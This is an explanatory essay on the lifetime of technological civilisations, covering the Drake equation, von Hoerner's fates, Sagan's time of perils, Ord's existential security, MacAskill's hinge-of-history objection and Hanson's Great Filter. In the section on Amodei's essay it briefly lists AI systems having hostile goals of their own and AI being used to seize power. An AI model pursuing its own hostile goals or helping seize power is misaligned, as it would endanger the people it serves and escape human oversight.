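# Whether Technological Civilisations Survive Their Own Technology

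## The question and where it comes from

A technological civilisation is a society able to alter its whole planet or to signal across interstellar distances. Humanity is the only known example, and it became one recently. Its first very powerful radio transmitters and its first nuclear weapons both date from the 1940s, and some astronomers in the early 1960s suspected that the two were linked. If the physics that lets a society signal to other stars also lets it destroy itself, every such society enters a period in which its own technology may end it, and its long-term survival depends on getting through that period. Astronomers and philosophers still disagree about whether every such society faces this period and whether the period ever ends.

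The question took numerical form at Green Bank, West Virginia, in November 1961. A year earlier the radio astronomer Frank Drake had spent 200 hours there listening to two Sun-like stars for artificial signals, as Shostak, in *The Value of "L" and the Cosmic Bottleneck* (2009), recounts. The press attention prompted the National Academy of Sciences to ask Drake for a meeting on whether such searches could succeed. He invited everyone he knew who was interested, which came to twelve people. Drake, in *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, recalled that he wanted one topic for each session, realised that the topics multiplied together would give the number of civilisations one could hope to detect, and put the product on the blackboard as an agenda:

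N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are detectable now. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who was at the meeting, soon published the factors with his own values. Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, gave them roughly as follows:

- R, the number of stars that form each year (10)
- fp, the fraction of stars with planets (1)
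- ne, the number of planets in each system that suit life (1)
- fl, the fraction of those planets on which life starts (1)
- fi, the fraction of inhabited planets that produce intelligent, tool-using life (0.1)
- fc, the fraction of those that produce a technical civilisation (0.1)
- L, the average number of years for which such a civilisation goes on communicating

As in any steady population, the number of detectable civilisations (N) equals the rate at which they arise times the average time they stay detectable (L). Sagan's values for the first six factors multiply to 0.1, or one new civilisation every ten years, so N is a tenth of L in years. Drake's rule of thumb is that these factors multiply to about 1, which makes N about equal to L. If civilisations stay detectable for 70 years, the Galaxy holds seven of them on Sagan's figures and about seventy on Drake's, among a hundred billion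 stars or more.

### Why L came to dominate

In 1961 only the rate of star formation rested on good measurements. Half a century later Drake, in *Reflections on the Equation*, could report that a very large fraction of stars have planets, and that ignorance of L now accounts for most of the uncertainty in N. (That is true only for someone who shares his confidence that life and intelligence arise readily. Plenty of people don't.)

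Before Green Bank, physicists had little to say about L, the lifetime of technological societies. In their 1959 paper proposing a radio search (reprinted in Cosmic Search, 1979), Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison wrote that this lifetime was unknown and that some societies might last for geological ages. Nuclear weapons gave people a reason to guess low. Shostak points out that if species always develop the bomb at about the same time as radio, they become able to destroy themselves just as they become noticeable, and L might be a few centuries or less.

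Sagan first presented his paper as a talk in Los Angeles on 15 November 1962, less than three weeks after the Cuban missile crisis ended. He called it "a sober possibility" that L for Earth would be measured in decades. He considered two extremes. In one, civilisations destroy themselves within a century of learning to communicate, and the Galaxy holds fewer than ten at a time. In the other, they learn to live with themselves and probably never destroy themselves, so they last more than 100 million years and the Galaxy holds over ten million at a time. Sagan guessed that at least a few per cent of civilisations learn to live with themselves, which gave him an average L of ten million years and an N of about a million.

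### Von Hoerner's table of fates

Sagan was replying in part to the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, whose estimates he thought far too pessimistic. In a short *Science* paper, *The search for signals from other civilizations*, von Hoerner (1961) treated the "technical state of mind" as temporary. He listed five possible fates and gave each a probability and a typical lifetime. The first three columns below show the figures usually quoted from the paper, and the last column is probability multiplied by lifetime.

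| Fate | Probability | Lifetime (years) | Share of the average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life on the planet | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Destruction of higher life only | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| Physical or mental degeneration, then dying out | 15% | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| No limit | 0% | – | 0 |

The average lifetime comes to about 6,500 years, but 65 per cent of civilisations are gone within about a century and together contribute only 23 years to that figure. Nearly all of it comes from the minority that avoid destroying themselves and later decay or lose interest.

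The average depends more on the zero in the last row than on any other entry. If just 1 per cent of civilisations lasted ten million years, the average would rise from 6,500 years to over 100,000. Sagan and von Hoerner disagreed mainly about this entry. Sagan needed only a few per cent of civilisations to last as long as stars do, and he could have accepted von Hoerner's pessimistic proportions for nearly all the others.

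Drake used to make the same point in lectures by asking the audience to write down their own guesses at L. Suppose that of a hundred people, ninety say 100 years, nine say 2,000 and one says a billion. The mean is about ten million years, almost all of it from the single guess of a billion. Drake found this uncomfortable, and in his interview he suggested using the geometric mean instead, which he said gives about 10,000 years. The geometric mean doesn't solve the problem. In the example he had just used, where 99 per cent of civilisations last 70 years and 1 per cent last a billion, it is about 83 years. N depends on the ordinary mean anyway, because a civilisation that lasts a million times longer is a million times likelier to be around at any given moment. L can therefore be large even if nearly every civilisation has dreadful odds of lasting long when its technical phase begins.

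In the subtitle of his paper, von Hoerner warns that a civilisation may lose its "technical state of mind" before any reply to its signals can arrive. Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, later set out a simple version of the calculation. He assumed that 1 per cent of stars have a habitable planet and that each such planet goes through one technical phase lasting 100,000 years, a duration he called a free guess. The Galaxy then contains 40,000 technical civilisations about 500 light-years apart, and a reply takes 1,000 years. If the phase lasts only 6,500 years, the same formula gives a distance of roughly 1,400 light-years and a wait of some 2,700 years. According to Sagan, von Hoerner hoped that the first interstellar messages would explain how to avoid self-destruction, but on these numbers most civilisations that had to ask would be dead long before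 the answer came.

Later summaries tend to state his position more strongly than he did. *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020) attributes to him the view that scientific progress leads inevitably to complete destruction and biological degeneration. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) places him among early enthusiasts who thought that as many as 99 per cent of civilisations would destroy themselves before making contact. The table is less pessimistic than either summary, since a fifth of its civilisations only lose interest.

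The Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii and Sagan brought the question to a wide public in their 1966 book *Intelligent Life in the Universe*. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) credits both von Hoerner's paper and the book with the finding that any estimate of N is only as precise as the estimate of L. Unlike Sagan, Shklovskii eventually renounced the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, according to *The Drake Equation at 60*, because he believed that civilisations promptly destroy themselves. Mood as well as evidence may have shaped this view. Drake noticed over the years that the share of his audience guessing a short L changed with the political state of the world.

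### Extinction, collapse and the hazard rate

Von Hoerner's rows combine outcomes that later writers separate. Extinction leaves no survivors, while collapse ends the complex society but leaves some of its people alive, and may or may not be recoverable. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) distinguishes recoverable from permanent collapse. It suggests that humanity might recover even from widespread ecological devastation, but that a catastrophe could conceivably destroy so much of its infrastructure, knowledge and resources that large-scale technology never returns.

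Existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of a civilisation's potential. A war that killed most of humanity and set industry back a thousand years would not meet this definition if the survivors' descendants rebuilt what they had lost. Permanent stagnation could meet it even in a peaceful world. In 1973 von Hoerner described a society that puts survival above everything, finds some danger in every kind of progress, gives progress up, and stagnates irreversibly.

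The debate also needs the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe in a given period for a civilisation that has survived to the start of it. If the hazard rate per century is r and never changes, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ. Even at 1 per cent a century, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 69 centuries and to 37 per cent after a hundred, and it keeps falling towards zero.

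Von Hoerner applied the same arithmetic to the arms race. He reasoned that weapon systems become obsolete about every seven years, and that each change may upset the balance of power. If each change carries a 10 per cent chance of war, war is more likely than not to have broken out after 46 years. That period ended in 2019 without the war he feared. This is only weak evidence that 10 per cent was too high, because his assumption gave about a 45 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without such a war.

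Whether r stays constant matters far more than its starting value. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* models a cohort of civilisations under a constant yearly risk, and the share that has gone silent approaches 100 per cent however small the risk is. If r instead starts at 1 per cent per century and halves every century, the chance of catastrophe over all future time is only about 2 per cent.

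### The silence

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, in effect, where everybody was. The Galaxy is billions of years old, so if technological civilisations were common and lasting, some should have had ample time to spread or to build things visible from a great distance. Astronomers have found no sign of any such civilisation. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) uses both of the usual names for this puzzle, the Fermi paradox and the Great Silence.

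*Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) calculates that if intelligent life arises as readily as optimists suppose, and no more than one civilisation exists at a time, the typical lifespan cannot exceed about 5,000 years. If intelligent life is rarer, the same calculation allows a much longer lifespan. Our failure to detect other civilisations therefore limits the product of how often they arise and how long they last, but does not show which of the two is small.

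The inference has a second gap, because L measures how long a civilisation remains detectable, not how long it survives. Drake observed that cable and satellite television were already making Earth harder to notice, and thought that a civilisation's detectable radio phase might last only hundreds of years even without a disaster. Centauri Dreams' *Technosignatures and the Age of Civilizations* (2021) describes a scheme by the astronomers Amedeo Balbi and Milan Ćirković that sorts signs of technology by how long they last, from about a thousand years to about a billion. The longest-lasting could outlive their makers. A civilisation may also survive for a thousand years but spend much of that time dormant or rebuilding. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* simulates ten possible futures for Earth over 1,000 years, with collapses and recoveries, and tracks the proportion of that time in which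 an observer could detect anyone.

There are four broad views on this question. The most hopeful is that a civilisation faces a limited period of high existential risk, an idea Sagan made famous, and is permanently safe if it survives. A darker view is that most civilisations destroy themselves, so the main barrier between dead matter and a civilisation spread across the stars, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the Great Filter, still lies ahead of humanity. Others think that the improbable steps are behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, and that we see no sign of other civilisations because hardly any got this far. And some argue that the danger never ends, because new technology keeps creating new ways to fail.

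Choosing between them is hard because we know of only one technological civilisation. Von Hoerner remarked that statistics can be done with a single case, which gives a best guess at the average but no measure of its error. We don't have even one case for L, because nobody has observed a technological civilisation reach its end. Shostak cites a compilation in which published estimates of L differ by five orders of magnitude.

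Extrapolating from Earth's past does not fill this gap. Kaplan (1971), in *Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, warned that a forecast holds at best for about as long as the record behind it, which here means a few thousand years at most. For example, von Hoerner (1973) fitted a curve to 2,000 years of world population, found the match "alarmingly good", and noted that the curve reached infinity in 2026. He took this as proof that something drastic had to change. Growth has since slowed, and the population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Earth's record also carries a selection effect, because only a civilisation that has survived so far can look back on its past.

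## The view that the danger is temporary

The most hopeful of the four views is that a civilisation that survives its first few centuries with dangerous technology will probably last a very long time. Sagan assumed something like this in 1962, when he guessed that at least a few per cent of civilisations learn to avoid destroying themselves. Three decades later he explained why the danger might end, and philosophers have since made his account precise enough to use in calculations.

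### Sagan's time of perils

Sagan (1994) argued in *Pale Blue Dot* that the few centuries around the present are extraordinary because, for the first time, a species on Earth can wipe itself out and can also travel to other worlds. The same technology gave us both abilities. He estimated that someone arriving at a random moment in Earth's history would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of landing in this period (roughly 450 years out of 4.5 billion).

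Part of Sagan's evidence for the danger is that people lived with both CFCs and nuclear weapons for about four decades before they knew how dangerous they were. Chemists invented CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered that they attack the ozone layer until 1974. Physicists built nuclear weapons in 1945, but nobody understood the global consequences of a thermonuclear war until 1983. Sagan thought it likely that other dangers of our own making, perhaps worse ones, are still undiscovered. The CFC case also supports the hopeful half of his view, because a worldwide ban was taking effect fifteen years after the discovery.

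Sagan then suggested that the same thing may happen on many planets. Life forms slowly, intelligence evolves, and a species discovers that there are laws of nature and that knowing them can save or take lives on an enormous scale. Some civilisations agree on limits to the use of this power and survive what he called the "time of perils". The rest perish through bad luck or carelessness. He thought humanity was in danger because "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise".

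Sagan thought a civilisation could not avoid the test by giving up its technology. A simple farming society would need powerful rulers to suppress new knowledge, and he expected them to abuse their power until people rebelled. Going back to hunting and gathering would be worse, since the Earth could feed at most a few tens of millions of hunter-gatherers and it is hard to see how the population could fall that far without a catastrophe. Either society would also be helpless against a large asteroid. The remaining option was to go forward, which for Sagan meant changing government, industry, ethics, economics and religion within decades and eventually settling other worlds. He conceded that this might be too difficult for us.

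### Parfit's decisive period

The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view. In 1984 he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and that if we act wisely, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could then spread through the Galaxy. Common Dreams (2021) interprets his "next few centuries" as the time that may pass before people can live independently of Earth.

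The philosopher William MacAskill notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that Parfit's books assert this claim without arguing for it. He finds only one argument for it, in a talk Parfit gave in 2015. Parfit reasoned that settlements in space would protect humanity from dangers such as a large asteroid, so the time before we spread out is the most dangerous.

In the same talk he gave a reason to think the stakes are unusually high. He thought it fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. If so, only we can found a civilisation that fills the Galaxy and lasts for billions of years. Sagan, by contrast, imagined many species facing this danger and some surviving it, so he had to explain why we see no survivors. He answered that space is vast and that they are unlikely to have reached us yet.

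### Ord's precipice

The philosopher Toby Ord made the fullest case for the view in *The Precipice* (2020). In a Future of Life Institute interview about the book, he starts by pointing out that humans have survived natural hazards for some 2,000 centuries, so the risk from them can't be very great. If nature had posed even a 1 per cent risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion.

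Ord dates the end of this safety to 16 July 1945, when American scientists set off the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test. According to The Irish Times' review, scientists on the project had realised in 1942 that the explosion would be hotter than the centre of the Sun, and they openly speculated that it might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air.

The date doesn't depend on that one gamble. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) describes Ord's main claim as being that nuclear weapons raised human-made risks to our survival above natural ones for the first time. This claim is more modest than it sounds, because the natural risk is so small. The few bombs that existed in 1945 could not have killed everyone, so the date makes most sense as the start of a rise in risk.

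Ord thinks humanity's power keeps growing while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all", and he calls the situation unsustainable. At anything like the level of risk he estimates, humanity could not survive many centuries. The dangerous period therefore ends within a few centuries, either because humanity reduces the risk or because the risk destroys humanity.

If the risk really is that high, this is a good argument that the period will be short, but not that it will end safely, because extinction would also end it. The researcher Carl Shulman does give reasons to expect a safe ending, in a comment that Pablo quotes in an Effective Altruism Forum entry on the time of perils. He expects the rate of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, mostly because richer societies with better technology can defend themselves against each of the main threats.

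Ord calls the safe condition existential security. It does not require zero risk, which he considers impossible. In a passage that *What is existential security* quotes, he asks humanity to bring this century's risk down to a very low level and then keep reducing it, so that the total risk over the whole future stays small. The reduction must continue because even a very low risk, if it stays constant, makes catastrophe almost certain eventually.

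Security is only the first stage of Ord's plan. The second is what he calls the Long Reflection, when people who are no longer in immediate danger work out what kind of future would be best before they do anything irreversible. Humanity would start to achieve its potential only after that. He sees no need to hurry, because the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and a species that learned to live elsewhere might have trillions.

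### Amodei's technological adolescence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up Sagan's question in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026. It opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact* in which a panel asks an astronomer what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She says she would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei imagines the same story on thousands of worlds, in which a species learns to use tools and then goes through the crises of industrialisation and nuclear weapons. If it survives those, it meets "the hardest and final challenge" when it builds machines that think.

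The AI he has in mind would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, would work for days or weeks without supervision, and would run as millions of copies. He compares it to a country of geniuses that suddenly appears somewhere in the world, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. He gives five answers:

- The AI systems might have hostile goals of their own.
- Terrorists and others who want destruction might use them to cause far more of it.
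- A dictator or a rogue company might use them to seize power.
- They might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
- The sheer speed of change might destabilise the world in ways nobody foresees.

For Amodei, getting through the danger means reaching "adulthood", when a civilisation has addressed the risks and uses powerful AI with skill and compassion to raise everyone's quality of life. The alternative he names is "slavery and destruction". Survival alone would therefore not be enough. A permanent AI-backed tyranny would be a failure even if nobody died, which fits the definition of existential risk. Amodei doesn't say how low the remaining risk would have to be, or how anyone could tell that the risks had been addressed. He thinks our odds are good if we act decisively and carefully.

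His timescale is far shorter than Sagan's or Ord's. He wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could also take considerably longer, and he expected "the years in front of us" to be impossibly hard. Like Sagan, he thought the test was unavoidable. He considered it untenable to stop AI development, or even slow it substantially, because other companies and authoritarian states would carry on. At most, he thought, democracies could slow down slightly if they denied autocracies the chips needed to catch up.

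The claim that AI is the *final* challenge matters most here, and it is the one Amodei argues for least. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made a similar claim, calling the challenge "probably the last" that humanity would ever face. One reason to think so is that trustworthy AI could help prevent later dangers. Amodei hopes it will but says this is not guaranteed. He also expects AI to compress a century of scientific progress into a decade, which would bring both new dangers and new defences sooner.

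Amodei also has a commercial interest in how people see the problem. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considers the essay partly a marketing message because its remedies suit Anthropic's brand, though without accusing Amodei of insincerity. This is a reason to examine the remedies more closely, but it has little bearing on whether the danger will pass.

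### The hypothesis and its arithmetic

Sagan, Parfit, Ord and Amodei all describe high risk followed by low risk, without saying exactly how high, how low or for how long. The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that they are right, gives their view an exact form in *High risk, low reward*. Humanity faces a constant existential risk r in each of N perilous centuries. If it survives all of them, the risk drops to a much lower post-peril level. The chance of getting through is the chance of surviving N centuries at a constant hazard rate:

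P(getting through) = (1 − r)ᴺ

Thorstad uses 20 per cent per century as his example of a pessimistic estimate. The table compares it with a risk of 1 per cent.

| Length of the perilous period | Chance of getting through at r = 20% | Chance of getting through at r = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 98% |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 95% |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 90% |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 82% |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 61% |

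In Thorstad's comparison, someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long and happy life ahead if they survive it, has every reason to concentrate on the weekend. If they faced the same daily risk for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did.

The higher a person's estimate of the present risk, the sooner they must expect the danger to end if they think humanity is more likely than not to survive. A risk of 20 per cent a century would have to end within about three centuries, while a risk of 1 per cent a century could last for nearly seventy.

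The risk also has to fall very far after the dangerous period. If the risk per century then stays constant, a civilisation survives on average for about one century divided by that risk. A risk of 0.1 per cent gives roughly 100,000 years. To last the 100 million years that Sagan had in mind in 1962, a civilisation would need a risk of about one in a million per century, which is 200,000 times lower than 20 per cent. Thorstad adds that people usually call the present dangerous because we have powerful new technology. Future technology will probably be more powerful still, so by that reasoning the danger would seem to grow.

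### The hinge of history objection

Some philosophers are suspicious of the hypothesis because it implies that, if humanity survives, people alive today live in a short, decisive period at the beginning of a very long history.

Sagan had already responded to a version of this worry from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Gott reasoned that an observer probably lives somewhere in the broad middle of their species' lifetime, so a young species is unlikely to last very long. From humanity's age alone, he calculated with 97.5 per cent confidence that it would last at most 8 million more years. Sagan replied that we also know we have just become able to destroy ourselves and to leave the Earth, so our short-term prospects are worse than Gott calculated and our long-term prospects, if we survive, are better. He said he did not know which ability would matter more.

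MacAskill developed the worry further by asking whether we are among the most influential people ever. He defines how influential a time is by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then. To set a starting probability, he uses the self-sampling assumption, which means reasoning as if one were a random member of all the observers who actually exist in one's reference class. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion, it is one in a hundred million.

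Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability. MacAskill calculates that raising a claim's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would require evidence that favours it by a factor of about ten million. A good clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance supplies a factor of about three. The case for a time of perils consists of informal arguments about the future, and he doubts that these deserve much more weight than such a trial.

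MacAskill also calls the claim that we live at the most important moment in history "fishy", not just improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, but if the cards come out in perfect sequence, it is sensible to conclude that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, if we conclude that we live at the most important moment in history, we have probably made a mistake in our reasoning. People notice what is happening around them more than what happened long ago or will happen later, and they have thought their own time uniquely important before. MacAskill cites the Qin dynasty statesman Li Si, who urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

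The improbability comes entirely from assuming that a vast number of people are still to come. The objection therefore doesn't apply to someone who expects humanity to die out soon, or who thinks the danger never ends, because both views imply few future people. It is strongest against the hopeful view that the danger will pass. MacAskill is less sure that it applies to a time of perils than to the idea that AI will make civilisation's values permanent within a few decades.

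Mogensen replies that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity survives to have trillions of descendants, whereas Parfit's point was that our survival is in doubt. If we are uncertain how many people are still to come, the right starting probability is the average of 1/N over the possible futures, where N is that number in millions. Short futures contribute most to that average. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the probability of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least 1 in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's lower figure.

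This argument is a good defence of Parfit's claim that the present is critical. It gives less support to the belief that we will survive, because almost all of the probability it adds comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. The chance that we are both this influential and followed by a trillion trillion successors stays as small as before.

MacAskill also argues that people's influence over the future has grown with their knowledge. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most existential risks and held moral beliefs that we deplore, so our descendants will probably be better placed to influence the future than we are. Mogensen finds this surprising, since earlier people shape everything that later people inherit. He suspects that the trend depends on an unclear distinction between spending resources and investing them. In any case, our descendants could be wiser than us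 even if we live in the most dangerous period.

The best reply to the charge of fishiness is that we live in a period of unusually fast growth. The world economy grows by about 3.5 per cent a year, which can't continue. MacAskill calculates that even at 2 per cent a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the Galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be confined to a small part of any long history. A civilisation that invents quickly is also more likely to come across the few inventions that decide its fate. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument on the other side. He says that anyone who thinks it even 10 per cent likely that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least that much credence to our being among the most influential 10,000 years.

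This removes much of the suspicion, because the evidence that our time is unusual no longer depends on anyone's judgement about weapons or AI. But 10,000 years is a hundred centuries, and at a risk of 20 per cent a century the chance of surviving that long is about two in ten billion. Growth may well slow long before that limit. Even so, the growth argument doesn't show that the dangers will end within two or three centuries, and if present risk is as high as pessimists believe, civilisation is unlikely to survive them for much longer than that.

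Slower growth would not by itself make a civilisation safe. In an interview with Ord, Andy Fitch distinguishes transition risks, which arise while a society goes through a particular change, from state risks, which last as long as it stays in a vulnerable condition. An end to rapid invention would reduce the transition risks, but a civilisation could still keep its nuclear weapons.

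## The view that most civilisations destroy themselves

If even a few per cent of civilisations survived for as long as Sagan supposed, and some of them spread out, we should be able to see the results. We see none, so pessimists conclude that hardly any survive. Von Hoerner reached a similar view by thinking about war, but in *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) gave an argument that doesn't depend on any particular weapon.

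### Hanson's argument

Hanson starts from the claim that life spreads into whatever space it can use. It has filled every niche it could reach on Earth, and people have spread in the same way. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, European states explored instead. A species can spread even if only a few of its members want to, because those who settle new places leave more descendants than those who stay at home. He thinks even a society of virtual-reality addicts would expand, since it would want more and more matter and energy for its computers.

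He then argues that life could spread between the stars. A rich enough society could almost build slow, self-sufficient starships already, and small self-copying spacecraft run by machine intelligence might be possible within a few centuries. He gives our descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of starting to expand outwards at close to the speed of light within a million years. Once the expansion passed a certain size, no single disaster could stop it, because neighbours would resettle any failed colony.

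We would also notice alien settlement, because settlers change the places they settle. A civilisation that turned a star's asteroids into solar collectors, for example, would visibly alter the star's light. But Jupiter is intact, and astronomers can explain the stars and galaxies they see by lifeless processes alone. It is hard to see why aliens would leave nearly everything untouched, though they might keep a few places as nature reserves.

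If all this is right, then none of the billion trillion or so stars in the part of the universe we can see has given rise to an expanding civilisation. Hanson lists nine stages on the way to one:

1. The right star system, including organic molecules
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
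8. Where we are now
9. An explosion of colonisation

At least one of these steps must be extremely improbable. Biologists have plausible accounts of how each past step could have happened fairly easily, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how humanity could go on to settle the Galaxy, but these accounts can't all be right. The easier the past steps were, the less likely humanity is to get any further.

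The argument depends on premises that may be false. Interstellar travel may be so hard that a civilisation could survive for a very long time and never leave home. Large-scale engineering may be impossible, or may leave starlight looking natural. Hanson considers these possibilities and finds them less plausible than the idea that some step in biology is very unlikely. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, question whether we should have expected to find other civilisations at all, because they see a substantial chance that we are alone.

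Hanson himself suspects that most of the filter lies in the biological past. As an illustration rather than an estimate, he supposes that life had to pass about nine hard steps, each with an expected waiting time of about 30 billion years, and that only 1 per cent of stars are suitable. He adds a 1 per cent chance that humanity avoids both destroying itself soon and permanently banning colonisation. That chance accounts for only a factor of a hundred in a filter of around 10²², so nearly all the filter in this example is behind us, but our prospects are still terrible.

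### Why a late filter must stop nearly everyone

Self-destruction can explain the silence by itself only if it is almost universal. Suppose some civilisations have reached our stage in places where we could see the results, and each has the same chance of going on to expand. For us to expect at most one expansion, that chance can't exceed one divided by the number of civilisations. With ten civilisations, the limit is 10 per cent. With one in each of the hundred billion or so galaxies in the observable universe, the limit is about one in a hundred billion.

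Some astronomers blame the silence on social causes. Sagan and his colleague William Newman, for example, claimed that civilisations either destroy themselves in nuclear wars or lose their territorial aggression and with it any wish for a galactic empire. Hanson objects that such a theory works only if it holds almost without exception, and that its supporters gave no reason to expect this. He thinks it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological ruin. Even that would account for only six of the twenty or more factors of ten he needs to explain the silence.

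In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) argues that the disaster most likely to stop nearly all civilisations from spreading to other stars is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always destroys those who discover it. Some writers have suggested biotechnology. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are less likely because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. A collapse like that of the Roman or Mayan civilisation would not be enough, because some planets are billions of years older than Earth, and a species there could have failed a thousand times and still reached us hundreds of millions of years ago.

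The standard is so high because a single surviving civilisation could fill the Galaxy. Bostrom imagines self-copying probes that land on a planet or asteroid, build replicas from local materials and launch them towards other stars. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years. At a hundredth, they might need twenty million, still far less than the billions of years that intelligent life took to evolve on Earth.

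*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that the filter may lie in the statistics of survival in a generally dangerous universe, rather than in a single cause. If a civilisation has to get past ten independent dangers, and each destroys nine in ten of the civilisations that face it, only one in ten billion survives them all. No single danger has to be universal, but the combined odds of survival must be as low as they would be with a single cause.

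A late filter is easier to believe in if the dangerous period is long. Suppose that only one civilisation in a million survives. If getting from our stage to the stars takes ten centuries, the risk of destruction has to be about 75 per cent per century. If it takes a hundred centuries, the risk need only be 13 per cent per century, and over a thousand centuries, 1.4 per cent. A late filter therefore fits badly with Hanson's expectation that interstellar machines might be possible within a few centuries, unless the risk during those centuries is extreme.

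These figures also assume that every civilisation faces the same risk. If one in a hundred reliably survived because it had unusually good institutions, or biology that made its members less inclined to fight, the filter would stop at most 99 per cent. A late filter that stopped more than that would have to include a danger that careful and peaceful civilisations also face.

A late filter could also stop civilisations from expanding without destroying them. If every civilisation survived for a billion years but never left its home planet, we would see the same empty sky. The silence is evidence that civilisations don't expand visibly, but showing that they die takes a further argument. Hanson thinks that restraint would be hard to keep up, because it would require a government strong enough to control reproduction, local growth and even the spread of ideas. Bostrom adds that a civilisation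 that chose to stay at home might change its mind after fifty thousand years. Explaining the silence by permanent restraint everywhere therefore requires about as strong an assumption as explaining it by universal destruction.

### Why finding life would be bad news

Bostrom hopes our probes will find Mars completely lifeless. If life began independently on two planets around the same star, it has probably begun on millions of planets across the Galaxy. That would rule out the origin of life as the improbable step and make it more likely that this step is still to come. Finding more complex life would be worse news, because a fossil of a vertebrate-like animal would show that nearly all the past steps are easy.

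Suppose, for example, that the hard step is either the origin of life or something in our future, with equal probability. Suppose also that the chance of finding independent life nearby is 0.1 per cent if the hard step is the origin of life and 10 per cent if it is in our future. Finding such life would then raise the probability that the hard step is in our future from 50 per cent to 99 per cent.

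That result depends on leaving out a third possibility, that the hard step lies in our past but after the origin of life, for instance at the appearance of complex cells. Simple life would then be as common as if the hard step were still to come, so the chance of finding it is again 0.1. The table starts with all three hypotheses equally likely. Its last column assumes that the find is complex life, which is a hundred times more likely if the hard step is in our future than under either of the other two hypotheses.

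| Where the hard step lies | Before any find | After finding simple life | After finding complex life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 33% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Later in our past | 33% | 50% | 1% |
| In our future | 33% | 50% | 98% |

Finding simple life would be bad news on these numbers, but much less so than the first calculation suggested. Most of the probability lost by the origin-of-life hypothesis goes equally to the two remaining hypotheses. Anyone who already thought complex cells were the great obstacle would have little reason to be alarmed by bacteria on Mars.

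Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested the argument without assuming a single hard step. In their model, a habitable planet produces simple life with probability r, that life leads to a civilisation like ours with probability s, and such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe with probability q. If N is the number of habitable planets, the silence implies that N × r × s × q is not much more than 1. They chose starting probabilities for r, s and q, then updated them first on the silence and again on the discovery of life on one planet.

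When they treated r, s and q as independent, finding life lowered the expected value of q, as Bostrom said it should. This held both when they spread the starting probability evenly between 0 and 1 and when they gave far more weight to very small values. Finding a civilisation at our level lowered q much more than finding primitive life did.

The result reversed when Verendel and Häggström assumed that r, s and q are always equal. Their rationale is that some universes may favour complexity at every level while others hinder it at every level. If so, finding life suggests that ours favours complexity, which raises the expected value of q. They consider perfect equality too extreme, but they prove that the reversal still holds if a small amount of the independent version is mixed in. They call all such conclusions "highly tentative", because there is too little evidence to outweigh the choice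 of starting assumptions.

The difficulty of starting life and the difficulty of surviving technology seem more likely to be independent, because the chemistry that starts life has no obvious connection with whether societies can control their weapons. An easy origin is therefore weak evidence that the later political problem is easy too. Verendel and Häggström leave our own existence out of the evidence because every observer finds that they evolved. Those who accept the self-indication assumption would count it, and some of them conclude that it favours a late filter.

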